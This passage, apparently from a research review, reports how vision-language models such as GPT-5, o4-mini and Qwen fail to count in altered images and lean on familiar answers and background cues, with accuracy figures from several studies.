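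Each change recovered about a tenth or less of the 42-point difference between normal and altered images. The last change adds no information, so its benefit suggests that the models were not using some of the visual evidence they already had. But the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so even this small gain is an optimistic estimate.

Vo and colleagues obtained a much larger gain by removing backgrounds, which raised average accuracy from 17.0% to 38.1%. Their edits sometimes changed the subject too, so removing the background may not account for the whole gain.

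Ambiguous questions might explain some wrong answers, but they are unlikely to explain most of the counting failures. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about the species, and the spotless giraffe's coat could be "unusual" in several ways. However, people understood the counting questions as intended, and models averaged 53.8% accuracy even with the warning in the table to count only what they saw.

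Even a model that stops giving the usual answer may not count correctly. Vo and colleagues showed OpenAI's o4-mini labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. Training can also help. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model whose developers had trained it to count, scored 74.4% on the animals without hints.

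### Whether newer models do better

GPT-5 averaged 30.7% accuracy on the pictures from Vo and colleagues, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the five models in the main test. More than half of the gain came from counting chess pieces, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 84.7%. GPT-5 counted animal legs correctly only 4.8% of the time. Grok-4, another later model, averaged 17.7%.

The 2026 test by Alzahrani and colleagues includes newer models, but its higher scores are not evidence of progress because the pictures are different. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones. Two models that anyone can download, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored highest on altered images. The models ran with reasoning switched off in the main test, so the scores may understate what some of them can do.

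Larger models are not always better. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy on altered images rose with size in most families of open models, but not in Gemma-3. In the earlier study, the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones.

The search for misleading cues also gave mixed results. On COCO, Qwen3.5 depended less on the strongest cues than Qwen2-VL did. On 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5's recognition fell by 13.8 points without the strongest cues, while Qwen2-VL's fell by 6.7. Hosseini and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures because each model has its own strongest cues. They also ran the search on GPT-5, using photographs of objects strongly associated with particular surroundings. Its recognition rate was 13 points higher for dog sleds when there was snow, and 23 points higher for gymnasts' horizontal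 bars when there was a foam pit.
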